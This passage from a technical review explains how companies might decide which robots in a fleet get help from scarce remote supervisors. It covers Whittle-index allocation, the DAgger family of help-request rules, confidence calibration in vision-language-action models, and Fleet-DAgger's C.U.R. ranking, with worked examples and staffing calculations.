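In the model, each robot travels through a series of waypoints, for example on a delivery route. At each waypoint it is in either a normal or a fault state. During each time step it may reach the next waypoint, switch states, or stay as it is. The probabilities depend on the waypoint and on whether a supervisor is teleoperating the robot. Without a supervisor, a robot in a fault state remains there. In the simulations, each step adds a penalty of 2 for a normal robot and 4 for one in a fault state, plus 0.75 if a supervisor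 is helping. Penalties stop when the robot reaches its goal, and a penalty's weight falls by 1 percent for each step into the future.

Computing the best allocation for every possible combination of robot states is impractical because there are far too many combinations. A robot with seven waypoints has 15 possible states, so ten such robots have 15^10, or about 577 billion, combined states. The calculation would also have to start again whenever a robot joined or left the fleet.

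Dahiya and colleagues instead treat the fleet as a restless multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", in which a player must choose which few machines to play. The machines are called restless because they change even when nobody plays them. Here the robots are the machines, and playing one means assigning it a supervisor.

A number called the Whittle index makes the choice manageable. The idea is to consider one robot at a time and imagine that it must pay a fee for every time step of help:

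1. Start with a fee so low that the cheapest plan uses help in every state.
2. Raise the fee until the cheapest plan gives up help in one state. The fee at that point is the state's Whittle index.
3. Continue until every state has an index, then do the same for the other robots.
4. While the fleet is running, look up the index of each robot's current state. Send the *M* supervisors to the *M* robots with the highest indices, leaving out any robot whose index is zero or less.

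The index is thus the highest fee at which help is still worth having. As an example, take two robots that are stuck at their last waypoint. One step of help frees the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.6. A robot that stays stuck forever costs 4 units a step, which comes to 400 in total after the 1 percent reduction per step. The index is the fee that makes one step of help cost the same:

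fee + 4.75 + 0.99 × chance that help fails × 400 = 400

The answer is about 356 for the first robot and 237 for the second, so the supervisor should go to the robot that is easier to free. Smith's rule gives the same order because the easier robot will take less of the supervisor's time. If the harder robot were more dangerous, the company would have to include that danger in the costs.

The method works only if the problem is indexable, meaning that as the fee rises, the set of states in which the robot does better without help never shrinks. If a state could leave that set, help there would be worthwhile at a high fee but not at a lower one, and no single index could describe it. Dahiya and colleagues derived two inequalities that are enough to establish indexability, which a company can check separately for each waypoint of each robot.

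Whether the inequalities hold depends on the kind of fault. If a supervisor can drive the robot straight on to its next waypoint, as when a strange obstacle has stopped it, the problem is always indexable. If the supervisor can only reset the robot, which must then try the same stretch again, the inequalities hold only when faults are infrequent enough and the reset works often enough. In one example, the reset needs at least a 14.6 percent chance of success per step. The inequalities are stricter than necessary. Of 1,000 random problems with the same 1 percent reduction, 940 were indexable but only 452 satisfied the inequalities.

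### Simulated delivery robots

Dahiya and colleagues tested the index on simulated robots in a city, each with seven waypoints and random probabilities of progress and faults. For up to four robots and two supervisors, they could also calculate the optimal allocation. They ran 100 problems 100,000 times each. The index stayed within 13 percent of the optimal cost and did worst with many robots per supervisor.

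For larger fleets of up to 25 robots, they compared the index with simpler rules:

- A reactive rule sends supervisors only to robots in a fault state and chooses among them at random.
- A look-ahead rule considers the effects of help over the next one or two steps and then assumes that no more help will come.
- A benefit rule ranks robots by how much help would save now, as if each robot could have its own supervisor from then on.

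The index gave the lowest average cost per robot, followed by the benefit rule and then the reactive rule. With nine robots and three supervisors, the index also took less than two millionths of a second to choose, whereas looking two steps ahead took 62 seconds, by which time the robots' situations would have changed.

The reactive rule is a weak baseline, since few companies would choose among stuck robots at random. The index's margin over the benefit rule is better evidence for the index, because both rules use the same information about each robot. Dahiya and colleagues did not test the index against first come, first served or Smith's rule. In their model, supervisors can also switch robots at every step without losing time, which favours a method that constantly recalculates its ranking. When supervisors need time to get oriented after each switch, a slightly worse ranking that changes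 less often might do better.

### Learning, wrong scores and shared causes

All these models treat a robot's abilities as fixed. In a fleet that learns from its supervisors, a session with one robot can prevent later requests from many others, so it may be worth more than the time it saves that robot. None of the rules above accounts for this benefit, but some of the priority scores for learning fleets do.

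Learning can also make a staffing calculation out of date. If better training halved the number of requests in the warehouse example, the mean wait with three supervisors would fall from 4.8 minutes to 13 seconds. A new policy could also increase requests, at least for a while. After each update, a company would have to remeasure the request rate and the probabilities used to calculate any Whittle indices. Recalculating the indices is quick, but it may take a long time to collect enough data on rare faults.

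Wrong inputs are a problem even without learning. Dahiya and colleagues assume that the company knows each robot's chances of success and failure exactly. Wang and colleagues tested their policy with wrong estimates, such as half the true chance that an agent would find its answer. The average cost above the optimum rose from 0.1 percent to at most 0.74 percent, but the worst case rose from 1.8 to 10.3 percent. When the estimate of the person's availability was too low, the simpler policy that ignored delays between tasks did better on average.

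Errors in a priority score can matter much more during a surge. Suppose one of the forty warehouse robots is dangerous and the other 39 can wait. With a correct score, one of the four supervisors reaches it immediately. If ten harmless robots share its top score and the order among the 11 is random, the dangerous robot waits 1.8 minutes on average. If it wrongly has the lowest score, it waits 18 minutes. A company that can't eliminate both false alarms and missed dangers should usually prefer false alarms, as long as they don't become so common that every robot is marked urgent.

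The models' most serious weakness is that a single event can affect many robots at once. Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently, and Dahiya and colleagues assume that one robot's state doesn't affect another's chances. A power cut, a network failure or a faulty software update violates both assumptions, as happened with Waymo's robotaxis in a blackout in December 2025. Daw and colleagues allow for tasks that arrive in batches, but their staffing calculations treat the batches as independent.

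Ranking robots by uncertainty can become less useful just when the queue is longest, if many robots need help for the same reason. If forty robots lose the same map, their uncertainty scores may all jump to nearly the same value. Supervisors would then need other information to choose among them, such as what each robot is holding and whether anyone is near it.

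## Robots that decide when to ask, from 2017

Robots that need help must be identified before they can be ranked. In human-triggered help, a person watches the robots and takes over when one seems to be going wrong, while in robot-triggered help, each robot monitors itself and sends a request.

Researchers still use systems in which a person decides when to help a robot. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots, includes a comparison in which an operator watches the robots and takes over when one needs correcting. But watching becomes unreliable when one person monitors several robots, as Cummings and Mitchell found with their drone operators.

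Many of the early rules for when a robot should ask for help came from research on training policies. The names of these rules end in DAgger, after an older training method in which the robot acts and a human supplies the correct action for every situation it reaches. Supplying all those actions takes a lot of human time, so the later rules identify when a human is most needed.

### Disagreement and doubt

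Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, proposed a rule called SafeDAgger, which they presented at a conference in 2017. A second network runs alongside the policy and predicts whether the policy's action will differ too much from the human's:

ask for help if the predicted value of (robot's action − human's action)² > threshold

Zhang and Cho tested it on a simulated racing car, comparing steering angles. A rule-based program that knew the positions of the other cars stood in for the human. With only basic training, the car drove without fault as long as it could hand over control, which it did 7.1 percent of the time on an empty track and 10.8 percent in traffic. The program took over instantly, which a remote supervisor can't do. Zhang and Cho also tried predicting disagreement one second ahead and saw a similar trend, but one second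 is still short compared with the time a person needs to get oriented.

A single threshold is also too crude. A gripper five centimetres from where a human would put it may do no harm in open space, but on a crowded shelf it could knock over a glass. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) made this objection in *EnsembleDAgger* and added a second signal called doubt, which is the variance among the actions proposed by several copies of the policy. If five copies propose moving 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 centimetres, the variance is 0.4. If they propose 2, 5, 10, 15 and 18, the average is still 10, but the variance is 35.6. Under EnsembleDAgger, the robot may act only if both its doubt and its disagreement with the human are below their thresholds.

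In a simulated pendulum-balancing task, the disagreement rule let the policy act in scattered situations far from its training examples, where its action happened to match the expert's. The doubt rule mostly kept it to situations near those examples. Doubt also suits a remote fleet better because software can measure it when no human is connected. EnsembleDAgger's disagreement rule needs the human's action, which is not available until a supervisor takes over.

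Doubt, like other measures of uncertainty, can be low when risk is high. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks regularly take even an expert close to danger. A robot that relied on doubt alone would not ask for help at those moments if the situation was familiar.

### Separate thresholds for starting and ending help

SafeDAgger uses the same prediction to start and end help, so a robot near the threshold can pass control back and forth many times. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, used two thresholds instead:

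start help if predicted disagreement > upper threshold

end help if actual disagreement < lower threshold

A thermostat works in a similar way, switching the heating on at one temperature and off at a higher one. Once the supervisor is in control, the software compares what the supervisor does with what the policy would have done, so it no longer has to predict disagreement.

The gain comes from switching less often. Hoque and colleagues compare two supervisors who each perform 20 actions. One takes control ten times for two actions at a time, and the other takes control twice for ten actions at a time. Counting switches both in and out of control, the first makes 20 and the second makes four. If an action takes one second and a switch takes 15, the first supervisor spends 320 seconds and the second spends 80.

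A real robot that had to smooth, align and fold a crumpled cloth succeeded in eight of ten attempts with LazyDAgger's rule and two of ten with SafeDAgger's. LazyDAgger needed 21 switches instead of 53, although the supervisor performed 43 actions instead of 34. It took less human time overall if a switch lasted more than about 0.3 times as long as an action, which would be true of almost any remote service. Its longer sessions could still delay other robots waiting for help.

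In both of LazyDAgger's failures, the robot's action differed greatly from the correct one, but the software did not predict this, so the robot never asked for help. A better rule for when to end help can't solve that problem.

### Novelty, risk and a budget of requests

Later in 2021, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, combined doubt with an estimate of the chance of failure, to catch situations that are familiar but difficult. They call the first signal novelty. For the second, a separate network estimates the chance that the robot will reach its goal, giving less weight to success that is further away. Risk is one minus this estimate. The robot asks for help in either of two cases:

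novelty > novelty threshold, or risk > risk threshold

The company can set a target rate of requests, such as 1 percent of time steps, instead of choosing the thresholds directly. The software scores the situations the robot has already visited and sets each threshold so that 1 percent of them score above it. Help ends when the robot's proposed actions are close to the supervisor's and its risk is below the median for past situations.

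Because the 1 percent budget applies to each signal separately, the total request rate can be nearly twice that. In a simulated test, novelty triggered requests in 1.15 percent of time steps and risk in another 0.79 percent. A company that planned its staffing around the 1 percent figure would expect about half the requests it got.

In that test, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Hoque and colleagues trained the arm under each rule, then counted its successes with and without help.

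| Rule | Successes alone, of 100 | Successes with help, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 17 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 11 |
| Human decides when to help | 57 | 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49 | 12 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49 | 18 |

Both signals were useful, and risk alone was a poor basis for requesting help. But ThriftyDAgger's lead when the robot worked alone may come partly from extra teaching. During training, the human performed about 44 actions per successful attempt with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 20 when the human decided when to help.

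In the study most relevant to fleets, ten people each supervised three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger, they played a memory game between the robots' requests for help, and the three robots completed 9.2 tasks on average. When the same people had no game but had to watch all three robots and decide when to step in, the robots completed only 5.1. Robot-triggered help was worse than watching when the rule for requesting it was poor. With SafeDAgger, the robots sent 22.1 requests, compared with 7.9 for ThriftyDAgger, and completed 3.0 tasks.

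Hoque and colleagues also had a real surgical robot route a cable around four pegs. It succeeded alone in 12 of 15 attempts after training with ThriftyDAgger and in 10 of 15 after training with human-triggered help, a difference too small to favour either method. With human help available, it succeeded every time with both methods.

A budget makes the workload easier to predict, but the highest-scoring 1 percent of situations aren't necessarily the ones that need help. If a fleet moves to a more cluttered building, more situations will exceed the old thresholds and the robots will send more requests than planned. Raising the thresholds to get back within the budget would leave some robots in trouble without help. Hoque and colleagues suggest a lower budget at night, when fewer supervisors may be available. This would protect the staff from overload, but it wouldn't reduce the amount of help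 the robots need.

### False alarms and missed requests in a fleet of a hundred

A request rule can raise a false alarm, asking for help when the robot would have managed by itself, or it can miss a failure. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports both error rates for real robots running π0.5, a vision-language-action model (a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements). On a stove task, the best monitor caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in eight successful attempts.

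Suppose a robot with these error rates attempts a task every five minutes and fails one time in ten. It would raise a false alarm about every 44 minutes, which would hardly trouble someone supervising only that robot. A hundred such robots would attempt 1,200 tasks an hour, with 1,080 successes and 120 failures, and would send 135 false alarms and 87 genuine requests. If each took a supervisor one minute, the company would need at least four supervisors, and 61 percent of the time they spent handling requests would go to false alarms.

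The next table shows how a change in the company's threshold could affect four supervisors. The middle row uses the measured rates. The other two rows assume that a low threshold would catch 10 of 11 failures, with false alarms in a quarter of successes, and that a high one would catch half the failures, with false alarms in one success in 40.

| Threshold | False alarms per hour | Failures reported | Failures missed | Mean wait for help |
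|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 270 | 109 | 11 | Queue keeps growing |
| As measured | 135 | 87 | 33 | 2.8 min |
| High | 27 | 60 | 60 | 2 s |

The waits come from the Erlang C formula. A manager who looked only at the last column would choose the high threshold, under which half of the failing robots never ask for help. Waiting times don't include these missed requests, so a company has to count them separately, for example by checking a sample of attempts without a request.

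Improving the policy also increases the share of requests that are false. If robots failed only one time in a hundred and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, the robots would send about 149 false alarms and nine genuine requests an hour. Supervisors would find nothing wrong in 94 percent of cases and could easily start dismissing requests without looking properly, so the monitor has to improve along with the policy.

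A correct request for help can still come too late. On the stove task, the monitor raised the alarm a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt. When requests wait in a queue for an average of 2.8 minutes, such a warning is useful only if the robot also stops or moves to a safe waiting state.

### Calibration and ranking

A robot's confidence is its estimate of the chance that it will succeed. The estimate is well calibrated if the robot succeeds in 80 percent of the tasks for which it reports 80 percent confidence, and likewise for every other figure. A company can then work out how many failures to expect. To decide which robots to help, it also needs confidence to be lower for the robots that are about to fail than for the others.

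Good calibration on average doesn't guarantee that confidence ranks the robots correctly. Suppose all hundred robots report 90 percent confidence. Fifty work in tidy aisles and succeed 99 percent of the time, while the other fifty work in cluttered aisles and succeed 81 percent of the time. Together they succeed 90 percent of the time, so their confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a supervisor can't use it to tell that the robots in the cluttered aisles need help first. If the robots in tidy aisles reported 60 percent and the others 50 percent, their confidence would be badly calibrated but would rank the two groups correctly.

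AUROC, a common measure of ranking, is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen success, so random scoring would give 0.5. The stove monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* scored 0.84, and the best monitor for a task with cups scored 0.70. Because there were so few attempts, the 95 percent interval for the cups runs from 0.49 to 0.90, so that monitor may have been no better than chance. Each figure compares attempts at a single task, which is easier than comparing robots doing different tasks.

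Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured how closely four models' confidence matched their success in simulation. Like language models, these models output a series of tokens, each with a probability. Zollo and Zemel defined confidence as the average probability of the tokens chosen before the robot's first movement. Across 22 combinations of model and task set, with 500 attempts each, the average gap between confidence and actual success ranged from 4.6 to 38.1 percentage points. The largest gap was for OpenVLA, on a set of tasks where it succeeded 53 percent of the time.

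Their published figures also imply that, in all 22 combinations, a constant equal to the model's average success rate on the task set would have had a smaller mean squared error than the model's own confidence. A company would have to know the success rate in advance to use this constant, and couldn't rank robots with it. The model's confidence may still help rank them, but a good error score doesn't show that it does.

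Zollo and Zemel found that averaging a robot's confidence over all its steps so far made failures easier to distinguish from successes, but generally worsened calibration. They also found that confidence in the next movement could stay high after the task had failed. A robot that has knocked over a bottle may still have high confidence in its next arm movement, so a rule that uses this confidence to decide when to ask for help could miss the accident.

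Averaging a model's confidence across rewordings of the same instruction can improve its calibration. Zollo and Zemel used 20 rewordings of each instruction, which reduced OpenVLA's calibration gap from 8.8 to 5.3 points on one task set.

### Help requests from vision-language-action models

In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) turned this kind of uncertainty into help requests. They used the π0-FAST model to control a real robot arm in a toy kitchen. A small added network used several uncertainty measures for each token to determine at each step whether the robot needed help. They trained one version on expert-labelled steps and another only on whether each attempt succeeded.

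They compared both with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past data to set a threshold. Their target was to miss at most 20 percent of the steps where the robot needed help. The version in the table used entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens.

| Request rule | Needed help caught, familiar scenes | Requests correct, familiar scenes | Needed help caught, changed scenes | Requests correct, changed scenes |
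|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labelled steps | 78% | 80% | 43% | 73% |
| Trained on outcomes only | 19% | 85% | 10% | 71% |
| Conformal threshold on entropy | 82% | 32% | 75% | 45% |

Karli and colleagues created the changed scenes by moving objects and adding new ones. In these scenes, the rule that had worked best in familiar ones missed more than half of the steps where the robot needed help. The conformal threshold missed 25 percent, above its 20 percent target, and over half of its requests for help were unnecessary. Its guarantee holds only when new situations resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and a company can't ensure that in other people's kitchens.

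In real-time tests, the network trained on labelled steps triggered 0.71 requests per successful attempt, compared with 0.12 for the one trained on outcomes. With the first network, the fleet of a hundred robots would send up to 767 unnecessary requests an hour. With the second, it would send about 132, but far more robots would go without help when they needed it.

The 2026 research is mostly about finding better signals for when a robot should ask for help. Novelty has become a weaker signal because large policies can often handle scenes they have never encountered. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) warns that unfamiliar input alone does not reliably predict failure in these policies. A robot that asks for help whenever it encounters something new could therefore raise many false alarms in a home full of unfamiliar but harmless objects.

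The spread of a model's outputs is also a limited guide to when a robot needs help. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a separately trained uncertainty predictor was better than the entropy of the model's actions at identifying when to ask for expert help. *VLAConf* (2026) takes a related approach, estimating the chance of success from the model's internal activity, which also works for models that output continuous movements and have no token probabilities.

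One signal may not be enough for a fleet with varied work. In *VLA-FAIL* (2026), one signal did well when robots made fast, jerky movements, while another was better at catching robots that repeated the same failed action. Only the combination was reliable across tasks. Even a combined monitor can miss failures unlike any it has learned from. On the cups task in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, the monitor caught 8 of 14 failures, including all 6 on the second cup but none of the 4 on the first.

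*CalVLA* (2026) used the outcomes of past attempts to train the policy itself to report better confidence. The policy's confidence separated failures from successes better than several alternatives, but the robots succeeded less often. A company that made this change might get more accurate requests for help and still have more failures to deal with.

### Asking when help will be useful

All these rules estimate whether the robot is in trouble, but not whether a supervisor could help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* adds that second estimate for a robot exploring tunnels. The fixed rule used for comparison sends an alert if the robot moves less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or finds no new ground in 10 seconds. The learned rule also uses how much progress robots made after past help and how much they made alone. In simulation and in a study with people and a real robot, it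 improved exploration and reduced unnecessary alerts. It does not account for whether the supervisor is busy with another robot, so a fleet would still need an allocation policy.

A robot can also start with a request that takes less of the supervisor's time. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), the robot first asks what the person wants, and asks them to take control only if none of the actions it has generated would do the task. On a real task with a cup, the human intervention rate was 0.06, compared with 0.10 when a person watched and decided when to intervene, and 0.16 with EnsembleDAgger. The comparison counts a question with no takeover as a single step of human help, but a remote supervisor who first has to find out which cup the robot means could take considerably longer to answer.

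## Ranking a whole fleet for help, 2022 to 2024

A request rule such as ThriftyDAgger determines whether to request help for one robot at a time. If six robots exceed their thresholds while only two supervisors are free, the rule doesn't determine which of the six to help first. Research on interactive fleet learning, which began in 2022, covers both how to make this choice and how to train the whole fleet on the examples from every supervisor session.

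### Copying one operator's choices

An earlier project ranked robots by imitating a person. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) recorded which robot an operator chose to control in a simulated fleet of four, which was small enough to follow at once. They trained software to predict these choices, then used it to choose which robot the same operator would control in a fleet of twelve.

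They assumed that the operator gives each robot a score and tends to pick the higher ones:

chance of picking a robot = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all robots

If three robots have scores of 2, 1 and 0, an operator would pick them 67, 24 and 9 percent of the time. Training adjusts a small neural network until its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

An operator may pass over a robot they wanted to help because another robot is more urgent. A simpler method treats every robot the operator passed over as one that needed no help. In a simulation where a program played the operator, Swamy and colleagues' method agreed with the program's true first choice 79 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for the simpler method.

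Twelve people then steered robots through a video-game building full of hazards. They did significantly better when the software chose the robot than when they chose from all twelve robots themselves. The assisted sessions also produced slightly better training data, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. In a pilot test, the software only highlighted the robot it recommended, but people found this confusing and preferred automatic switching. In Lewis and colleagues' search experiments, however, people did no better when the system set the order, so the best display may depend on the task.

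Software that copies an operator can at best match that operator's judgement. Hoque and colleagues add that one person can struggle to watch and control even four robots at once, so the software may learn from poor choices. Their method, Fleet-DAgger, instead ranks robots by measurements of their condition and works with any number of supervisors.

### Return on human effort

In interactive fleet learning, *N* robots run the same policy and share *M* supervisors. A supervisor helps a robot in a fault state by giving it a hard reset, which takes a fixed number of time steps, and helps any other robot by teleoperating it, choosing one action per step. Software saves each teleoperated action with the robot's situation at the time and retrains the shared policy on all the examples collected so far, which don't include resets.

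Help for one robot can therefore change how all the others behave a few steps later, an effect that the Whittle index leaves out.

Hoque and colleagues look for the allocation policy with the highest return on human effort:

return on human effort = E[(M ÷ N) × Σ r(s, a) ÷ (1 + Σ ‖ω‖²)]

- *r(s, a)* is the reward a robot earns by taking action *a* in situation *s*. In the experiments, a completed task earns 1 and everything else earns 0.
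- *ω* is the allocation policy. ‖ω‖² is the number of ones in the assignment table it fills in, which is the number of supervisors who are helping a robot at that step.
- Σ is a sum over all time steps and, for the reward, over all robots.
- E is the average over many possible runs, because chance affects each of them.
- The added 1 prevents a division by zero when nobody helps.

For example, a hundred robots with ten supervisors might complete 900 tasks with 30,000 steps of help. Hoque and colleagues count human time in hundreds of steps, so the score is 0.1 × 900 ÷ 301, or 0.30. If another rule halved the help but completed only 810 tasks, the score would rise to 0.54 even though the fleet got less done.

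The score is also a poor guide to staffing costs. It counts only the time supervisors spend helping, not the time they spend idle, and *M* is in the numerator. If the company hired ten more supervisors who never helped a robot, its score would double to 0.60.

### One time step with five robots and two supervisors

Fleet-DAgger turns any priority score into an allocation. Hoque and colleagues recommend a score called C.U.R. (constraint, uncertainty, risk), which ranks robots in a fault state (a constraint violation) first, then uncertain robots, then robots at risk.

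In the example below, a hard reset takes five steps and a teleoperation session lasts at least five. The thresholds are 0.05 for uncertainty and 0.5 for risk, the values Hoque and colleagues used for a walking humanoid.

| Robot | Situation | Uncertainty | Risk | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lying on the floor | – | – | 1 |
| B | Three steps into a session with supervisor 1 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 3 |
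| C | Crossing an unfamiliar surface | 0.12 | 0.3 | 2 |
| D | Losing its balance on a familiar ramp | 0.02 | 0.7 | 4 |
| E | Five steps into a session with supervisor 2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | None |

1. The software scores and sorts all five robots. Robot E is below both thresholds, so its score is zero, and it would get no help even if a supervisor had nothing else to do.
2. Supervisor 1 stays with robot B, because two steps of the minimum session remain. Robot C ranks higher but has to wait.
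3. Supervisor 2 has completed the minimum session with robot E and is free. The software sends this supervisor to robot A for the next five steps.
4. Robots C and D get no help. They don't stop, and each takes whatever action its policy proposes.
5. The software adds supervisor 1's latest action to the shared examples and retrains the policy, which all five robots use from then on.

If robot D falls over at the next step, it will move from the bottom of the ranking to the top and need five steps of human work. A supervisor who took control a moment earlier might have prevented the fall. Hoque and colleagues rank uncertain robots second because the policy learns the most from a supervisor's actions where it has few examples to follow.

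C.U.R. ignores faults at the start of a run, giving fallen robots a score of zero. They stay where they are while the supervisors teach the robots that still work. An early reset would help little, because a robot with a poor policy would soon fall again. This phase lasted 250, 1,000 or 2,500 steps of a 10,000-step run, depending on the task. A company could do the same in a closed training hall, but it could not leave broken robots on the floor of a customer's home or a busy aisle for a quarter of the training period.

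Training the risk estimate also requires examples of faults. To collect them, Hoque and colleagues ran an early policy for nearly 20,000 steps on each task, which produced 376 falls by a humanoid, 63 falls by a four-legged robot and 47 drops by a robot hand. Simulated faults do no damage, but a company that wanted a similar estimate for spills of boiling water by real robots would have to stage the spills somewhere safe.

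### A hundred simulated robots

Hoque and colleagues tested C.U.R. on three simulated tasks: a humanoid walking, the four-legged ANYmal walking, and the four-fingered Allegro hand manipulating a cube. Each run had 100 robots, ten supervisors and 10,000 time steps, and the results are averages of three runs. The supervisors were programs that could already do the task well.

They compared C.U.R. with four alternatives. One gave robots hard resets but no teleoperation. Another chose robots at random, with about as much human time as C.U.R. used. The other two adapted EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger to fleets. Both serve robots whose success is in doubt first and robots in a fault state last, the reverse of C.U.R.'s order.

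C.U.R. completed the most tasks on all three, and its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times higher than that of the alternatives. That is the widest gap in any of the comparisons, which include weak rules, so a company shouldn't expect as large an improvement over a sensible rule of its own.

The walking robots also needed fewer hard resets under C.U.R. than under the alternatives, but the hands needed more. Hoque and colleagues suspect that the cube task was too difficult to learn in the time available, and that each reset therefore gave a hand another chance to drop the cube.

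Further tests removed parts of the rule or changed its settings. C.U.R. completed more tasks than every reduced version, including one without the opening phase. Early in the cube task, however, ranking by uncertainty alone had a much better return on human effort. It had completed very few tasks by then, but it had probably used almost no human help either, so the ratio of tasks to help was high.

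A minimum session length of five steps gave a better return than a minimum of one step or of 20 or more. With very short sessions, the robot gets control back too early. Long sessions waste human time, and the robot may also learn less from them, because the examples come from situations it might never reach without the supervisor's steering.

In a physical trial, four robot arms in two laboratories about a kilometre apart each pushed a small block towards a target. Two of the researchers supervised the arms, using a keyboard for remote pushes and moving the blocks by hand for hard resets. C.U.R. again led on completed tasks, resets, idle time and return on human effort, but Hoque and colleagues call the margin small. They think risk was harder to estimate from camera images than from the simulator's exact measurements. The uncertainty signal was also less useful with human supervisors, who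 often had several equally good pushes to choose from.

### How well random help teaches

After each simulated run, Hoque and colleagues stopped all teleoperation and ran the finished policies for another 10,000 steps, with supervisors giving only hard resets. This tested what the robots had learned, separately from the help they had been getting. The results, in the paper's appendix, are much less favourable to ranking.

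| How supervisors were assigned during training | Humanoid | ANYmal | Allegro hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resets only | 0 | 33 | 70 |
| At random | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| Uncertainty, then faults | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
| Uncertainty and predicted failure, then faults | – | – | 4,296 |
| C.U.R. | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |
| The supervisor program itself | 894 | 293 | 21,609 |

The numbers are completed tasks. On the humanoid, C.U.R.'s lead over random assignment is no larger than the variation between runs. On the hand, random assignment produced a clearly better policy than C.U.R. did. Ranking by uncertainty did worse than random assignment on both, even though the reason to help uncertain robots first is that supervisors' actions on them should teach the policy the most.

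Hoque and colleagues don't explain why the policy learned so well from random help. Random help may cover situations roughly as often as robots encounter them, while an uncertainty ranking keeps sending supervisors to rare and peculiar ones. The comparison with the uncertainty ranking is also not quite fair. Only the random and resets-only rules were set up to match C.U.R.'s human time, so the policy trained under the uncertainty ranking may have had fewer examples.

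The best evidence for C.U.R. in this test comes from the ANYmal's falls. The policy trained under C.U.R. needed 64 hard resets, compared with 109 for the uncertainty ranking and 232 for random assignment. With the robot hand, C.U.R. led to fewer total drops than random assignment, but about the same number per completed task.

C.U.R. still completed more tasks than random assignment while supervisors were helping. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from getting help to the right robot in time, and less from teaching the robots better. A company could rank robots during busy hours and help a few chosen at random during quiet hours. Those sessions would add ordinary examples to the training data and reveal failing robots that had never asked for help.

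### From one supervisor to fifty

Hoque and colleagues also kept the fleet at 100 robots and ran C.U.R. with 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 supervisors. In both walking tasks, the robots completed more tasks with more supervisors, but hardly more with 50 than with 25. The return on human effort was highest with 10. With the robot hands, results were similar with 5 or more supervisors.

Robots fell faster than a single supervisor could reset them. For example, the humanoids that received only resets fell 11,925 times in 10,000 steps. At five steps per reset, that is about 59,600 steps of work, nearly six times what one supervisor could do in that time.

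This shortage can sustain itself. A supervisor who spends the whole shift on resets adds no examples, so the policy doesn't improve and the robots keep falling. The humanoids trained under C.U.R. with ten supervisors needed only 289 resets in the later test, which would occupy one person about 14 percent of the time. A learning fleet may therefore need far more staff in its first weeks than later, and a company that hires only enough people for the later workload might never get its robots to improve that much.

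Human attention may also limit larger real fleets. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the 2026 study of 96 robots, the benefit of human corrections levelled off as the fleet grew. One possible reason is that people had limited capacity to monitor and correct the robots.

The simulated ratio of ten robots per supervisor should not be copied into a staffing plan, because the model makes other generous assumptions besides perfect awareness and instant switching:

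- All supervisors act in the same way.
- All robots have the same sensors and the same set of possible actions.
- No robot affects another.
- Every hard reset takes equally long.
- All robots act in step, with no network delay.

The assumption that supervisors switch between robots instantly may matter most for staffing. If a supervisor needed five steps to understand a scene before a five-step session, each session would take twice as long, and ten supervisors would provide as much help as five do in the model.

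Hoque (2024), in *Scalable Lifelong Imitation Learning for Robot Fleets*, reports that network communication in the physical trial took 0.86 seconds for each step in which all four arms made a push. New software cut this to 0.31 seconds, or 0.58 seconds with the server 3,600 kilometres away. The delay did no harm because a block stays put between pushes, but a humanoid that has lost its balance could fall before a remote supervisor's first command arrived.

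Hoque also considers the request signals an open problem, since models generally give no warning when they fail to detect that a situation is difficult. Extra supervisors can't help a robot if the software never sends them to it.

### Several correct actions

The assumption that all supervisors act alike fails even for simple tasks. Suppose a robot has an obstacle straight ahead. One supervisor always passes 10 centimetres to the left of it, and another 10 centimetres to the right. Five copies of a policy, each trained on a different part of the data, might propose −10, −10, 10, 10 and 10 centimetres, where minus means left. All five proposals are correct, but their variance is 96, far above the 35.6 of the uncertain robot in the EnsembleDAgger example, so this robot would rank above robots that actually need help.

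A policy that outputs only one action can also average the two and drive straight at the obstacle. *IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of this in a simulated maze. Half of the examples went up at a fork and half went down, and an ordinary policy never got past the fork in 100 attempts.

Datta and colleagues used a different kind of policy, which gives every possible action a number called its energy. Actions like the ones people took get a low energy, so left and right can both score well while straight ahead scores badly. To measure uncertainty, they trained two such policies on different samples of the data and compared the probabilities that the two give to each action. Their measure is the Jeffreys divergence:

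divergence = Σ (p − q) × ln(p ÷ q)

Here *p* is the probability of an action under the first policy, *q* is its probability under the second, ln is the natural logarithm, and the sum covers all actions. If both policies give left and right a 50 percent probability each, the divergence is zero, and the robot can carry on with either policy. If one gives left 90 percent and the other gives left 10 percent, the divergence is 3.5, and the robot has good reason to ask for help.

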